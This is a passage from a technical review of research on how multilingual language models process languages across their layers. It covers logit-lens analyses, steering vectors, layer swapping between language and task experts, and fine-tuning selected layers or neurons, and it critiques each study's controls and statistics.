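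A larger model seems to be better at converting intermediate answers into the output language, but not at finding those answers. On four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B had about the same intermediate accuracy as the 8B model but higher final accuracy. Translation still caused a large share of the 70B model's failures.

### Two repairs for factual recall

Word translation only requires the model to understand the source word. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a harder task, completing statements such as "The main religion in Thailand is". They tested Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, on 477 facts in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model got only 21.3% right in the five languages other than English.

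Lu and colleagues checked whether the logit lens's top token at layer 21 was the correct English answer. It was in 21.7% of the errors, so the model apparently had the answer but failed to translate it. In the other 78.3%, the model had not found the English answer. This is nearly the reverse of what Bafna and colleagues found. Recalling a fact is harder than understanding a word, but the criterion also differs, since Lu and colleagues accepted only English at a single layer. By their counts, translation would be responsible for 12% of the errors if they checked layer 20, 22–25% for layers 21 to 25, and 51% for layer 26. The last figure may be inflated, because a fragment counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the English answer.

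In about a quarter of the cases where the final answer was correct, the correct English answer was not the top prediction at layer 21. So even in this model, the English step does not seem strictly necessary.

Lu and colleagues built a steering vector for each failure point. Both are averages over all the languages and types of fact, and both go into the state at the last token:

- **The translation vector** is the average state for prompts that explicitly ask for a translation minus the average state for factual prompts. On its own, it worked best at layer 21.
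- **The recall vector** is the average state for factual prompts with five solved examples. It worked best at layer 3, at twice its original strength.

The translation vector is based on the idea that the model can translate better than it does during recall. When asked directly, the model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly. Recall and direct translation both relied mainly on the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the activations in those blocks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5.

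These are the averages for the five non-English languages on test questions. "Converted correctly" is the share of facts with a correct English answer that also ended in a correct final answer:

| | English answer found | Converted correctly | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 29.3% | 39.6% | 20.1% |
| Translation vector | 33.5% | 67.7% | 31.5% |
| Recall vector | 51.6% | 61.1% | 39.4% |
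| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% | 41.2% |

The translation vector alone adds 11.4 points and the recall vector alone adds 19.3, but together they add only 21.2. Adding the translation vector to the recall vector therefore gains less than two points.

If the stages were separate and each vector repaired only one of them, their combined gain should exceed the sum of their separate gains, because better conversion would also help with the newly recalled facts. The rates in the table imply that better conversion alone would add about 8 points, better recall alone about 9, and both together about 23, if we count only answers that pass through English. Instead, each vector improved both steps, and using both improved conversion no more than using the recall vector alone.

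This shortfall could also arise because the facts that the model recalls only with help are harder to convert. Another possible cause is the change of layer. In the combined test, Lu and colleagues added the translation vector at layer 25 instead of layer 21, because that combination had done best on their validation set. Measuring conversion on the same facts and using the same layers in every condition would control for both.

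The recall vector also seems less specific than its role suggests. It raised English accuracy from 61.3% to 72.2%, although English answers need no conversion and English questions presumably engage the English recall mechanism already. Its best position, layer 3, would fall in MWork's understanding stage. The vector may simply make the model treat the prompt as a question that needs a short answer. Giving the model five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

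Using both vectors together also helped in most languages tested on a second dataset, and in most languages with Qwen2.5 3B. The translation vector helped most in languages with non-Latin scripts. It raised accuracy from 2.4% to 24.7% in Chinese, but by less than one percentage point in French.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tried a different fix, a linear shortcut that bypasses the computations in the final layers. The shortcut improved both accuracy and consistency across languages, which is further evidence that the last layers can lose an answer the model already has.

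### Three steps in the feed-forward blocks

Li, Cao and Liu (2026), in *FFN Lens*, examined what triggers the units that write the final word. For each layer, they rank the feed-forward units by how much each one raises the score of the target token t,

contribution(m) = α(m) (v(m) · u(t))

where α(m) is the unit's activation and v(m) the vector it writes. They keep only the highest-ranked units and set their number at 1% of the length of the hidden state, which gives 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. The input weights of each of these units form one column of a matrix V, and the method keeps only the part of the state h that the units can respond to:

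h′ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ h

Applying the logit lens to h′ then shows which words, if any, this part of the state resembles. For the translation of "near" into Spanish *próximo*, the results in Llama were as follows:

| Step | What the units respond to | Example | Layers in Llama's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent translation | Nothing readable as a related word | Stray spaces and code fragments | 22–25 |
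| Semantic mapping | Synonyms of the source word, in any language | "closest", "closer", "nearer" | 26–27 |
| Self emphasis | Pieces of the target word | "pr", "Pr" | 30–31 |

The same order appeared in Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B, and on fill-in-the-blank questions as well as translations. The steps differed in length between models, however. For translations into Spanish, latent translation averaged 9.9 layers in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma, while self emphasis averaged 1.6 in Qwen and 4.4 in Gemma.

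These three steps do not correspond to MWork's three stages. Li and colleagues mapped only the second half of each network, so their first step is not the early conversion of a question into English. In Vicuna 7B, which also has 32 layers, MWork assigns layers 9 to 30 to task-solving and only the last two to generation. The first two steps, and part of the third, would therefore fall inside MWork's task-solving stage. MWork also treats the feed-forward blocks in that stage as a source of knowledge, while in Li and colleagues' account they build the output word.

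Layers are assigned to the first step, "latent translation", if their top words are not in a dictionary or have no clear relation to one another or to the answer. This shows that the lens cannot decode the input to these units, but it does not show that they are translating anything.

Li and colleagues then switched off the selected units in each step. The model's answer changed in 32% of cases for latent translation, 62% for semantic mapping and 37% for self emphasis. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by about 5,100, 10,700 and 147, respectively. They conclude that semantic mapping produces the content and that self emphasis mainly makes the model more confident in it. The perplexity figures support this, but they chose units that raise the answer's score, so switching those units off should change some answers in any layer. They report no comparison with other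 units of similar strength.

### From single words to running text

Bafna et al. and Li et al. worked mainly with single words, and Lu et al. with one-word answers. Such tasks suit the idea of conversion unusually well because the answer is a content word with an obvious equivalent in other languages, and the model has to produce it only once. In ordinary French text, many tokens are articles, endings or parts of words, and there is no English word to convert into them.

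Bafna and colleagues include four examples of sentence translation that show the difference. In one, the model translated a French sentence meaning "I mean, I'm already nervous enough as it is" into Chinese. At layer 27 of 32, the lens gave:

> 我mean是我我already cukup nervous了

The pronoun 我 ("I") and the particle 了 were already in Chinese, "already" and "nervous" were in English, and "enough" appeared in Indonesian as *cukup*. Two layers later, only "already" was still in English. The tokens therefore switched language at different layers, and in this example the grammatical words switched early, if they ever took an English form at all. This fits the earlier finding that function words rarely have an English match in the middle layers of Aya and Llama.

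The line is also not an intermediate draft of the sentence, because the lens reads each of its tokens on a separate pass, after the model has already written the previous words in Chinese. Those words make the output language increasingly obvious, so conversion should be easier than for an isolated word. But a long answer also gives the model many more chances to fail, as Command R's nine confusion points show.

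Writing running text also involves decisions that can't be tested with a word list. The patching experiments with colour adjectives showed that a model may decide which word comes next before it switches to the output language. Bafna and colleagues ask whether a model solves a longer task once for the whole answer or piece by piece as it writes. If it works piece by piece, task-solving and conversion into the output language alternate throughout the answer, even if their order is fixed within each pass.

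A text can also have the right language and content but still read like a translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written text with several kinds of reference text and found traits typical of translations in every language, most strongly outside English. An English-leaning middle stage would help to explain these traits in other languages, but not in English. Translated text in the training data could produce the same pattern without any internal conversion.

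## Layer swapping: combining a language expert with a task expert

If the outer layers of a model handle language and the middle layers solve the task, developers should be able to improve each group separately and then join them. They could build a model that does mathematics in Swahili without collecting mathematics problems in Swahili, which are scarce. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. Their method also tests whether stages can be swapped between models.

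### Building one model from two

They fine-tuned one copy of the model, the **mathematics expert**, on English word problems. They fine-tuned another, the **language expert**, on general instruction data in one target language (Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese). This data included translation and question answering but no mathematics. Each run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

Bandarkar and colleagues then looked at which weights had changed. In the language experts, the largest changes were in the attention blocks of the first and last few layers. In the mathematics experts, the first half of the model hardly changed, while the second half changed a lot. To make room for the language expert's changes, they tried undoing the mathematics expert's smaller ones, but preserving the gains required keeping the updates to more than 70–80% of the parameters. Undoing changes by location worked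 much better. When they reset the first five and last two layers to their original values, the mathematics experts kept their improved performance.

In the first mathematics expert, the gains survived without the changes to the last two layers, even though these layers were among those that had changed most.

**Layer swapping** builds on this observation. It takes the first b layers and the last u layers from the language expert and most of the middle layers from the mathematics expert. Between them, there can be a transition zone in which each layer is an average of the two experts' layers:

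θ(ℓ) = [α(M) θ(M, ℓ) + α(L) θ(L, ℓ)] / [α(M) + α(L)]

Here θ(M, ℓ) and θ(L, ℓ) are the weights of layer ℓ in the mathematics and language experts, and the αs set how much each expert contributes. In the largest swap that worked well, layers 1–5 and 31–32 came from the language expert, layers 6–7 and 29–30 were averages of the two experts' layers, and layers 8–28 came from the mathematics expert. Averaging also worked best for the embedding table and the output step. The combined model needs no further training.

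### Results on MGSM

Bandarkar and colleagues kept three versions of each expert, which gave nine pairs per language. The table shows the percentage of MGSM problems solved, first as an average and then as a maximum:

| | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| Language expert | 24.7 / 25.6 | 20.0 / 22.4 | 33.5 / 35.2 | 35.9 / 36.8 |
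| Mathematics expert | 29.5 / 32.8 | 20.1 / 24.0 | 38.3 / 44.4 | 42.7 / 44.8 |
| Average of both experts | 29.3 / 32.0 | 20.9 / 26.4 | 36.8 / 38.4 | 38.7 / 40.0 |
| Swapping, default setup | 32.4 / 36.4 | 22.7 / 27.6 | 37.1 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 40.8 |
| Swapping, best setup | 32.8 / 37.2 | 23.0 / 27.6 | 38.7 / 45.2 | 40.1 / 43.2 |

The Swahili expert was no better at mathematics than the original model, but its layers raised the mathematics expert's average from 29.5% to 32.4%, a small gain of about seven problems out of 250. The language training seems to have helped only in combination with the mathematics training.

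In Japanese, default swapping lowered the average from 42.7% to 38.5%. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this happened because their Japanese experts were weak, having barely improved on other tests, and because the English mathematics training already transferred well to Japanese.

According to the paper's abstract, swapping beats the individual experts and other merging methods by 10% across the four languages. This can only be a relative gain, because no language gained ten points over the mathematics expert. Even as a relative gain, it fits only some of the comparisons. Averaged over the four languages, default swapping and the mathematics expert both score 32.7%, while the best swapping setup scores 33.7%, about 3% higher in relative terms. The 10% figure is closer to the advantage over averaging the two experts' weights, which is 7% for average scores and 12% for maximum scores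 if swapping uses its best setup.

For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a single model on both datasets. It averaged 32.1%, practically the same as default swapping, and did slightly better over all the MGSM languages (46.0% compared with 44.1%). The researchers put more weight on the maximum in Swahili, which was 37.2% for swapping and 32.8% for joint training. But the swapping maximum is the best of nine pairs, each with several possible setups, while the joint training maximum is the best of three checkpoints. More attempts will usually produce a higher maximum even if the methods are equally good.

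### What a successful swap shows about the stages

Taking three, four or five early layers and zero, one or two late layers from the language expert worked about equally well. The transition zones gave no statistically significant benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues explain that their experts had trained so briefly that their internal representations had probably not moved far apart.

No late layers had to come wholly from the Swahili expert, which fits poorly with a staged account, in which the last layers put the answer into Swahili. But MGSM scores only the final number, so changes to the last layers could make a model much more fluent in Swahili without raising its score.

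The published comparisons also lack three useful controls. One would swap a random set of layers, and another would reverse the swap, taking the middle layers from the language expert. The third would combine the mathematics expert's middle layers with the original Llama's outer layers. This third control would show how much of the Swahili gain comes from the Swahili training, and whether the Japanese loss came from removing the mathematics expert's outer layers or from adding the Japanese expert's.

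Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested a wider range of boundaries. They combined language experts with an expert trained on English examples of refusing harmful requests. In their fixed version of the method, Llama 3.1 8B took its first eight and last four layers from the language expert, while Qwen3 8B took its first four and last eight. The combined Llama models gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of harmful prompts on average over four languages, compared with 53.9% for the language experts.

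They also tried nine pairs of boundaries for Bengali in Llama. These are the MGSM scores, with the rows and columns showing how many layers came from the language expert:

| | Last 2 | Last 4 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| First 8 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| First 10 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 |

In the right-hand column, moving the early boundary by two layers in either direction lowers the score by five to nine points. In the middle column, boundaries at six and eight give almost the same score. With only 250 problems, some of this variation is probably noise, but there is no sign of a single correct boundary. Shin and Hwang conclude that hand-picked boundaries do not carry over reliably between settings.

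Their alternative chooses layers automatically by how much training changed them in each expert. In Korean, training had changed the outer layers more in the language expert and the middle layers more in the safety expert, but the pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili. Bandarkar and colleagues could undo some of the largest changes in the mathematics expert without losing its gains, so the size of a change may be a poor guide to its importance.

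Merging can also work without assigning layers to stages. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that searches for the best merging coefficients. It merged an English mathematics model with versions of Mistral 7B for other languages, and the merged models beat both starting models by 10–20% on translated mathematics problems. A successful merge is therefore weak evidence for stages unless its success depends on which layers come from which model.

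### Freezing layers instead of replacing them

Swapping discards much of what each expert learned. It seems more sensible to train only the layers that the final model will use. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Falcon 3 7B. These are the average MGSM scores over the four models and three languages, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu:

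| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original models | 19.0% |
| Mathematics training only | 19.6% |
| Language training only | 20.3% |
| Both datasets mixed | 20.4% |
| Swapping, with unused layers frozen during training | 20.4% |
| Alternating training | 21.0% |
| Swapping, with all layers trained | 21.5% |

Alternating training switched between the datasets at every step. A step on mathematics updated only the parameters assigned to mathematics, and a step on the target language updated only the rest. The best method was to train two complete experts and discard parts of both, although Bandarkar and Peng had expected alternating training to work best because the two sets of parameters could adapt to each other.

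The differences are small, which Bandarkar and Peng attribute partly to starting from models that already had extensive training of this kind. A statistical test found significant differences between the methods. However, for methods that divide the parameters, Bandarkar and Peng tried three divisions and generally reported the best. Training on mixed data involves no such choice, so this selection may explain part of swapping's 1.1-point lead over it.

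To explain why full training works better, they took the mathematics experts and compared freezing some parameters from the start with training everything and resetting the same parameters afterwards. The scores are for MGSM in English, where the original models averaged 78.4%:

| Parameters left at their original values | Frozen from the start | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.1% |
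| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| All attention, plus feed-forward blocks in the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Middle layers (control) | 78.2% | 78.9% |

Resetting did as well as freezing or slightly better in every case. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that the extra parameters help the model find better values for the ones it keeps, much as cutting down a trained network works better than training a small one. For the three divisions they actually used, though, the advantage was at most 0.4 points, or four of the 1,000 problems that the four models attempted in total.

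The last row is a control that the 2024 study lacked. Training only the middle layers brought most of the gain in mathematics, while training only the outer layers brought none. This supports the idea that the middle layers matter more for mathematics, although the middle group is also larger, with 20 layers to the outer group's 12 in a 32-layer model.

The row above it is relevant to MWork, in which attention does the reasoning. The models kept most of their gain in mathematics even when none of their attention weights had changed, so learning to solve more problems did not depend on changing those weights. Attention may still play a part in reasoning, because the original attention blocks were still working.

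Bandarkar and Peng also looked for ways to predict which experts would combine well. A language expert's scores on general comprehension tests predicted the quality of the combined model better than its scores on mathematics in the same language did. For mathematics experts, English MGSM scores were more predictive than scores in the target language. This is what one would expect if each expert contributes a different ability.

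### Do small changes simply add up?

There is an explanation that needs no stages. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the effect of changing one layer hardly depends on what happens in the others, so the effects approximately add up:

score(combined) ≈ score(original) + Σ g(ℓ) · Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the change in the weights of layer ℓ, whichever expert it comes from, and g(ℓ) describes how the score responds to changes in those weights.

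Suppose the mathematics expert gains 6 points in Swahili, 5 from its middle layers and 1 from its outer layers. The language expert gains 4 points, 1 from its middle layers and 3 from its outer layers. Combining the mathematics expert's middle layers with the language expert's outer layers gains 5 + 3 = 8 points, more than either expert, while averaging the two experts gains only 5. The real averaged models also tended to score between the two experts.

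In this example, layer swapping only requires that mathematics training help more in some layers and language training in others. The middle layers do not have to pass a finished result to the outer ones. The relative benefit of the two kinds of training could shift gradually through the model, in which case many boundaries would work about equally well and no transition zone would be needed.

The changes in the 2024 experts were small. Their learning rates, which control the size of each training step, were between 0.00000002 and 0.0000002. Bandarkar and Peng also cite several studies in which changes to individual layers combined almost linearly, and give this as one reason layers from separate experts fit together so well.

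If the effects add up, however, adding both experts' complete changes should work better than swapping, with a gain of 10 points in the example. The closest published comparison is between layer swapping and task arithmetic, which adds scaled versions of both experts' changes. In Shin and Hwang's study, task arithmetic scored 50.0% on MGSM with Llama and fixed layer swapping scored 49.6%. With Qwen3, the scores were 53.1% and 55.9%. These results do not clearly favour either method, and the comparison depends on how task arithmetic scales the changes.

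Merging can fail when training has changed the models more. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 3B on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. The copies that translated from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu averaged 18.2 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, but the best merged model scored only 3.6. Merging worked much better when the copies translated from these four languages into English, so the conflict came mainly from the different output languages.

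The copies differed most in the last layer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their hidden states for the translated text scored between 0.10 and 0.25 there, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 two layers earlier. When Gain and colleagues gave the merged model the last five layers of the copy for the target language, its score rose from 3.6 to 7.2. Replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2.

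This comparison with random layers is good evidence that the last layers have a special role in producing the output language. But restoring these layers alone left most of the loss in place. The earlier layers were still averages of four heavily trained models, so the experiment does not cleanly test whether they could work for any language.

### English middle layers in models that reason in other languages

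*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) used a different pair of experts. Both had learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, one in English and the other in another language. Models often do better when they reason in English, but users who do not read English cannot follow the reasoning.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 10 billion tokens per model. For French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, they trained one model to reason in the language of the question and another to reason in English about questions in that language. A further model saw only English. Lasbordes and colleagues then put the middle layers of this English model into each model that reasoned in another language. The scores are averages over tests of school and competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming:

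| | Reasons in own language | With English middle layers | Reasons in English | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 89% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | All |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 60% |

After the swap, the written reasoning stayed in the target language nearly 100% of the time. In French, the swapped model scored 97.4% on school mathematics, beating both the model before the swap and the model that reasoned in English. On competition problems, which were the hardest, it scored 59.1%, above the 55.7% before the swap but below the 62.8% for the model that reasoned in English.

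To choose the layers, Lasbordes and colleagues moved different blocks of ten consecutive layers into the French model, whose 36 layers they number from 0. The reasoning stayed in French as long as the block ended by layer 22, and often switched to another language if it extended further. Accuracy improved noticeably only when the block included the middle of the model, so they chose layers 13–22. They made this choice using the same French tests as in the final comparison, which may inflate the French result. The German, Spanish and Swahili models used the same layers without a new search and still improved.

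The boundary did move for Chinese. With layers 13–22 from the English model, about 60% of the reasoning texts switched to English partway through. Taking only layers 13–20 fixed this and let the model reason reliably in Chinese.

This success is harder to attribute to tiny weight changes, because the learning rate was 250 times the highest rate in the 2024 experiments. But the models had learned from translations of the same material, which changed their middle layers in similar ways. Across the six languages, the average cosine similarity of these changes was about 0.6 in layers 13–22 and much lower near the input and output. The layers may therefore be interchangeable because the models had learned nearly the same thing in them. This supports a shared middle region, though not necessarily one with sharp boundaries.

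Replacing the English middle layers with German or Chinese ones removed the improvement, leaving the French model at 72.1% or 72.3%, compared with its original 72.4%. The model could therefore use middle layers trained in another language with almost no loss of accuracy, as one would expect of a shared space, but only the English layers improved it.

Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the English model could build its reasoning on middle-layer representations that already leaned towards English, which agrees with the biased-space reading. Another possible explanation is that the English middle layers learned from better examples. The English training data was original, while the rest was machine-translated in short pieces and lost some coherence. They acknowledge that translation errors mainly affect the non-English models. Training the English model on text translated into another language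 and back would help distinguish the two explanations.

On a test written by native speakers, where many questions concern local culture, the swapped models' scores rose by about two points in German, Spanish and Swahili and fell by less than one point in French and Chinese. The models should have done worse on questions about local customs if the middle layers had carried over American assumptions.

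The French result also held in a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, where the swap raised the average from 53.6% to 55.0%, compared with 55.5% for reasoning in English.

Part of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in understanding the question. Lasbordes and colleagues also gave the Swahili model the same tests in English. It still reasoned in Swahili, but its score rose from 67.0% to 72.4%, even though its fine-tuning had included no English. This 5.4-point gain is larger than the 3.5-point gap between the Swahili models that reasoned in Swahili and in English. The gain would be consistent with a weakness in the early layers, which the swap left unchanged, but the experiment did not test where the loss occurs.

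## Fine-tuning only the layers or neurons a stage is said to use

If the Swahili model's remaining weakness lies in its early layers, training only those layers should fix it. More generally, if each stage has its own parameters, training only one stage's parameters should repair that stage and leave the others intact. It would also take less compute than training the whole model.

If fine-tuning only the layers or neurons assigned to a stage improves a model's Swahili, that is weak evidence on its own that the stage uses them, because almost any training on Swahili text might have the same effect. Researchers need at least two controls. Training an equal number of parameters elsewhere shows whether the location matters, and full fine-tuning shows how much of the possible gain comes from training the chosen part alone.

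### Training the first layers or the last

Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in Javanese and Sundanese with 52,000 machine-translated instructions and answers. They trained a few layers at either the start or the end of the model, added two at a time until they were training all 32, and tested the model on translating single words.

For translation into the new language, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no gain. For translation out of it, training the first layers soon came close to the result of full fine-tuning. Training backward from the output end barely helped until the trained block included the first layers.

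Salim and colleagues also trained only eight layers at a time. Training the first four and last four nearly matched full fine-tuning on word translation, but training the eight central layers barely changed the model's performance. This is a training version of the selective-damage test, and its result is clearer than that of the neuron ablations because the two sets of layers were the same size but had very different effects.

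However, the runs on the first layers also trained the embedding table, and the runs on the last layers also trained the output step. Each has 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B, about two thirds as many as a layer, so they may account for some of the effect. Scores rose gradually as the blocks grew, which supports a division of labour between the two ends of the model but not a sharp boundary.

### Repairing the output language

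*LinguaMap* starts from two kinds of failure. In a **language consistency bottleneck**, the model gives the right answer in the wrong language. In a **multilingual transfer bottleneck**, it answers in the right language but fails a task it can do in English.

Qwen3 32B sometimes answers correctly in the wrong language and sometimes answers incorrectly in the right one. On MMLU questions with Spanish instructions, it answered 76% correctly but responded in Spanish only 0.3% of the time. In Hindi, it used the right language 69% of the time but answered only 34% correctly, compared with 77% in English. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, it answered in the question's language just 8% of the time.

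To find the layers responsible, the researchers looked for the point where the logit lens shows the target language overtaking English and the hidden states of different languages start to diverge. In Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, this was layer 55. They used this result to identify the general region, but chose the exact layers by trial and error instead of training every layer from 55 onward. They tried training the last one to five layers for one to five epochs (passes through the data) and chose the best combination, which was the last two layers for Qwen and the last one for Bloom 7.1B.

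The training data consisted of 2,500 business questions with written reasoning, in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with a fifth held back for validation. These are the results for Qwen. The MMLU questions are on other subjects and have English instructions, while the MGSM prompts are entirely in English, French or Japanese:

| | Before | All layers trained | Last two layers | Random layers |
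|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, right language | 8.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| MMLU, right answer | 60.5% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| MGSM, right language | 65.6% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 65.9% |
| MGSM, right answer | 66.6% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 0.1% |

Bloom also reached at least 98% language consistency on every test, but it solved only 3.6% of the MGSM problems after training, so its results are mainly evidence about output language. Qwen reached at least 98% on all but one test, scoring 97.6% on reading questions that included misleading English text. The paper reports training 3–5% of parameters, but its counts work out to about 5% for Qwen (1.5 of 32 billion) and 7% for Bloom (0.5 of 7.1 billion).

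*LinguaMap* thus includes full fine-tuning and a control on location, but the location control is hard to interpret. A model that scores close to zero has broken down, possibly because training was unstable rather than because of which layers were trained. Training Qwen's last four layers for five epochs also reduced its accuracy to 2%, although those layers lie within the supposed output stage. A better control would train two neighbouring layers near the start or middle, with settings that keep the model working.

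The paper also reports that similarity between languages in the middle layers was virtually unchanged after training, and presents this as evidence that the repair left reasoning intact. This result was guaranteed, because changing the last two layers cannot affect the states that earlier layers produce for a given prompt.

Training the last two layers raised Qwen's accuracy on MGSM in English from 66.0% to 95.6%, although the training data contained no English questions and the model had already answered in English every time. The training may have taught the model to finish its reasoning and present its answer in the expected format, which would help in any language. Some of the gain in French and Japanese probably has the same cause.

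Accuracy also fell in some cases. On XQuAD in Hindi, the overlap with the correct answers fell from 29.5% to 17.1%, although nearly all the answers were now in Hindi. In an ablation with Bloom on MMLU, language consistency in English fell from 99% to 88% with the chosen settings, and to 54% when the last five layers were trained for as long. Fine-tuning the last layers had apparently made the model avoid English as well as follow the language of the question.

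### Training the detected neurons

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the neurons they had detected for each language, about 0.1% of the parameters of the base Mistral 7B model. They trained on Wikipedia articles, with no examples of the test tasks. With 400 documents per language, average scores across German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 4.4 points on XQuAD, 4.3 on X-CSQA, 3.4 on MGSM and 2.3 on XLSum.

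They repeated this for four languages with lower initial scores. The table shows averages over the four tasks, and the English row is also averaged over the four separately trained models:

| | No training | Random neurons | Detected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

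English gained 3.5 points without any English training text, more than any of the languages the models were trained on. Thai and Swahili gained more relative to their starting scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute the English gain to a clear division of neurons between languages. Such a division could explain why English did not get worse, but not why it improved. If the Thai neurons only helped the model understand and write Thai, training them should leave English scores about the same.

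A simpler explanation is that many of these neurons also matter for English, since the detection method does not exclude shared neurons. Training only the Thai neurons that are not on the English list would test this. Training random neurons on the same text produced no gain, so the text alone was not enough. But random neurons are again a weak control, since small updates to them may hardly change the model's output. A fairer control would use neurons that are not on the language's list but have effects as large as those of the detected neurons.

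Scores were lower with 800 documents than with 400. Zhao and colleagues blame overfitting to Wikipedia and suggest mixing in other sources. They did not compare their method with full fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how much of the possible gain their method achieved.

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, ran this comparison with LAPE neurons. They trained them on up to 100 million tokens of web text in each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

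| | Original | All weights | Random neurons | LAPE neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 11.6 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 28.8 | 11.4 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Belebele | 66.5% | 21.2% | 59.8% | 66.8% |
| General tests in English | 63.1% | 25.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |

Training random neurons produced about 85% of the gain in translation from English, so finding the right neurons was not necessary for much of that gain. The choice of neurons mattered more for preserving the model's other abilities. Training random neurons damaged reading comprehension and general ability, while training LAPE neurons did not. Full fine-tuning is a poor comparison here because it left the model below chance on several multiple-choice tests, which suggests that the training went wrong.

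In a test with 50 to 200 million tokens, scores rose with more text in five of seven languages and fell in Lithuanian and Maltese. The decline that Zhao and colleagues saw at 800 documents therefore does not always occur when a small set of neurons is trained on more text.

Mondal and colleagues had less success when they trained language neurons on an English task. Llama 3.1 scored between 80.1% and 80.2% on Vietnamese XNLI whether they trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese neurons or both, and training random neurons gave similar results. But they trained the Vietnamese neurons without any Vietnamese examples. The attention layers were also trainable in every run and may have learned the task by themselves.

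### Aligning the middle layers

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, target the shared space directly. They first measured alignment between languages by how often they could pick out a sentence's translation from its hidden state alone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but averaged below 50% over 1,190 language pairs. Languages with better alignment in the middle layers gained more from task training in other languages, although task training by itself did not improve alignment.

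They therefore alternated between training steps on the task and steps on pairs of translations. For a sentence s and its translation t, the alignment steps minimise

L = −log [e^(sim(h(s), h(t))/τ) / Σ e^(sim(h(s), h(v))/τ)]

where h is the average hidden state of a sentence at the chosen layer, sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the candidate sentences v in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the closest candidates count. Suppose there are two candidates and τ is 0.1. If the true translation has a similarity of 0.9 and the other sentence 0.1, the loss is about 0.0003. If both have a similarity of 0.9, it is 0.69. The model therefore cannot succeed by making all sentences alike.

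The main task was slot filling, which means labelling the details in a spoken command, such as the time in a request for an alarm. The models learned it in five languages, and the researchers tested them on 15 others. Alignment used a few hundred sentence pairs for each of the five weakest languages (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog). The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

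| | Llama 3 8B, task only | With alignment | Qwen2.5 7B, task only | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five training languages | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Fifteen other languages | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |

The gains were concentrated in the aligned languages and averaged only 0.5 points for languages in non-Latin scripts. In machine translation with Llama, alignment raised COMET, a learned quality score, by 1.1 points for translation from English into three new languages and by 0.2 points from those languages into English.

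Better alignment may not fully explain these gains. In Llama, translation retrieval over the 20 slot-filling languages, averaged over layers, rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but the score in new languages rose by only 1.5 points. In Qwen, retrieval did not improve (20.9% before and 20.5% after), yet the score rose by 1.8 points.

Liu and Niehues also compared three layers for the alignment loss in Llama:

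| Layer | Slot filling, new languages | Translation from English, new languages | Spread of slot-filling gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.0 | 80.1 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 80.7 | 2.6 |
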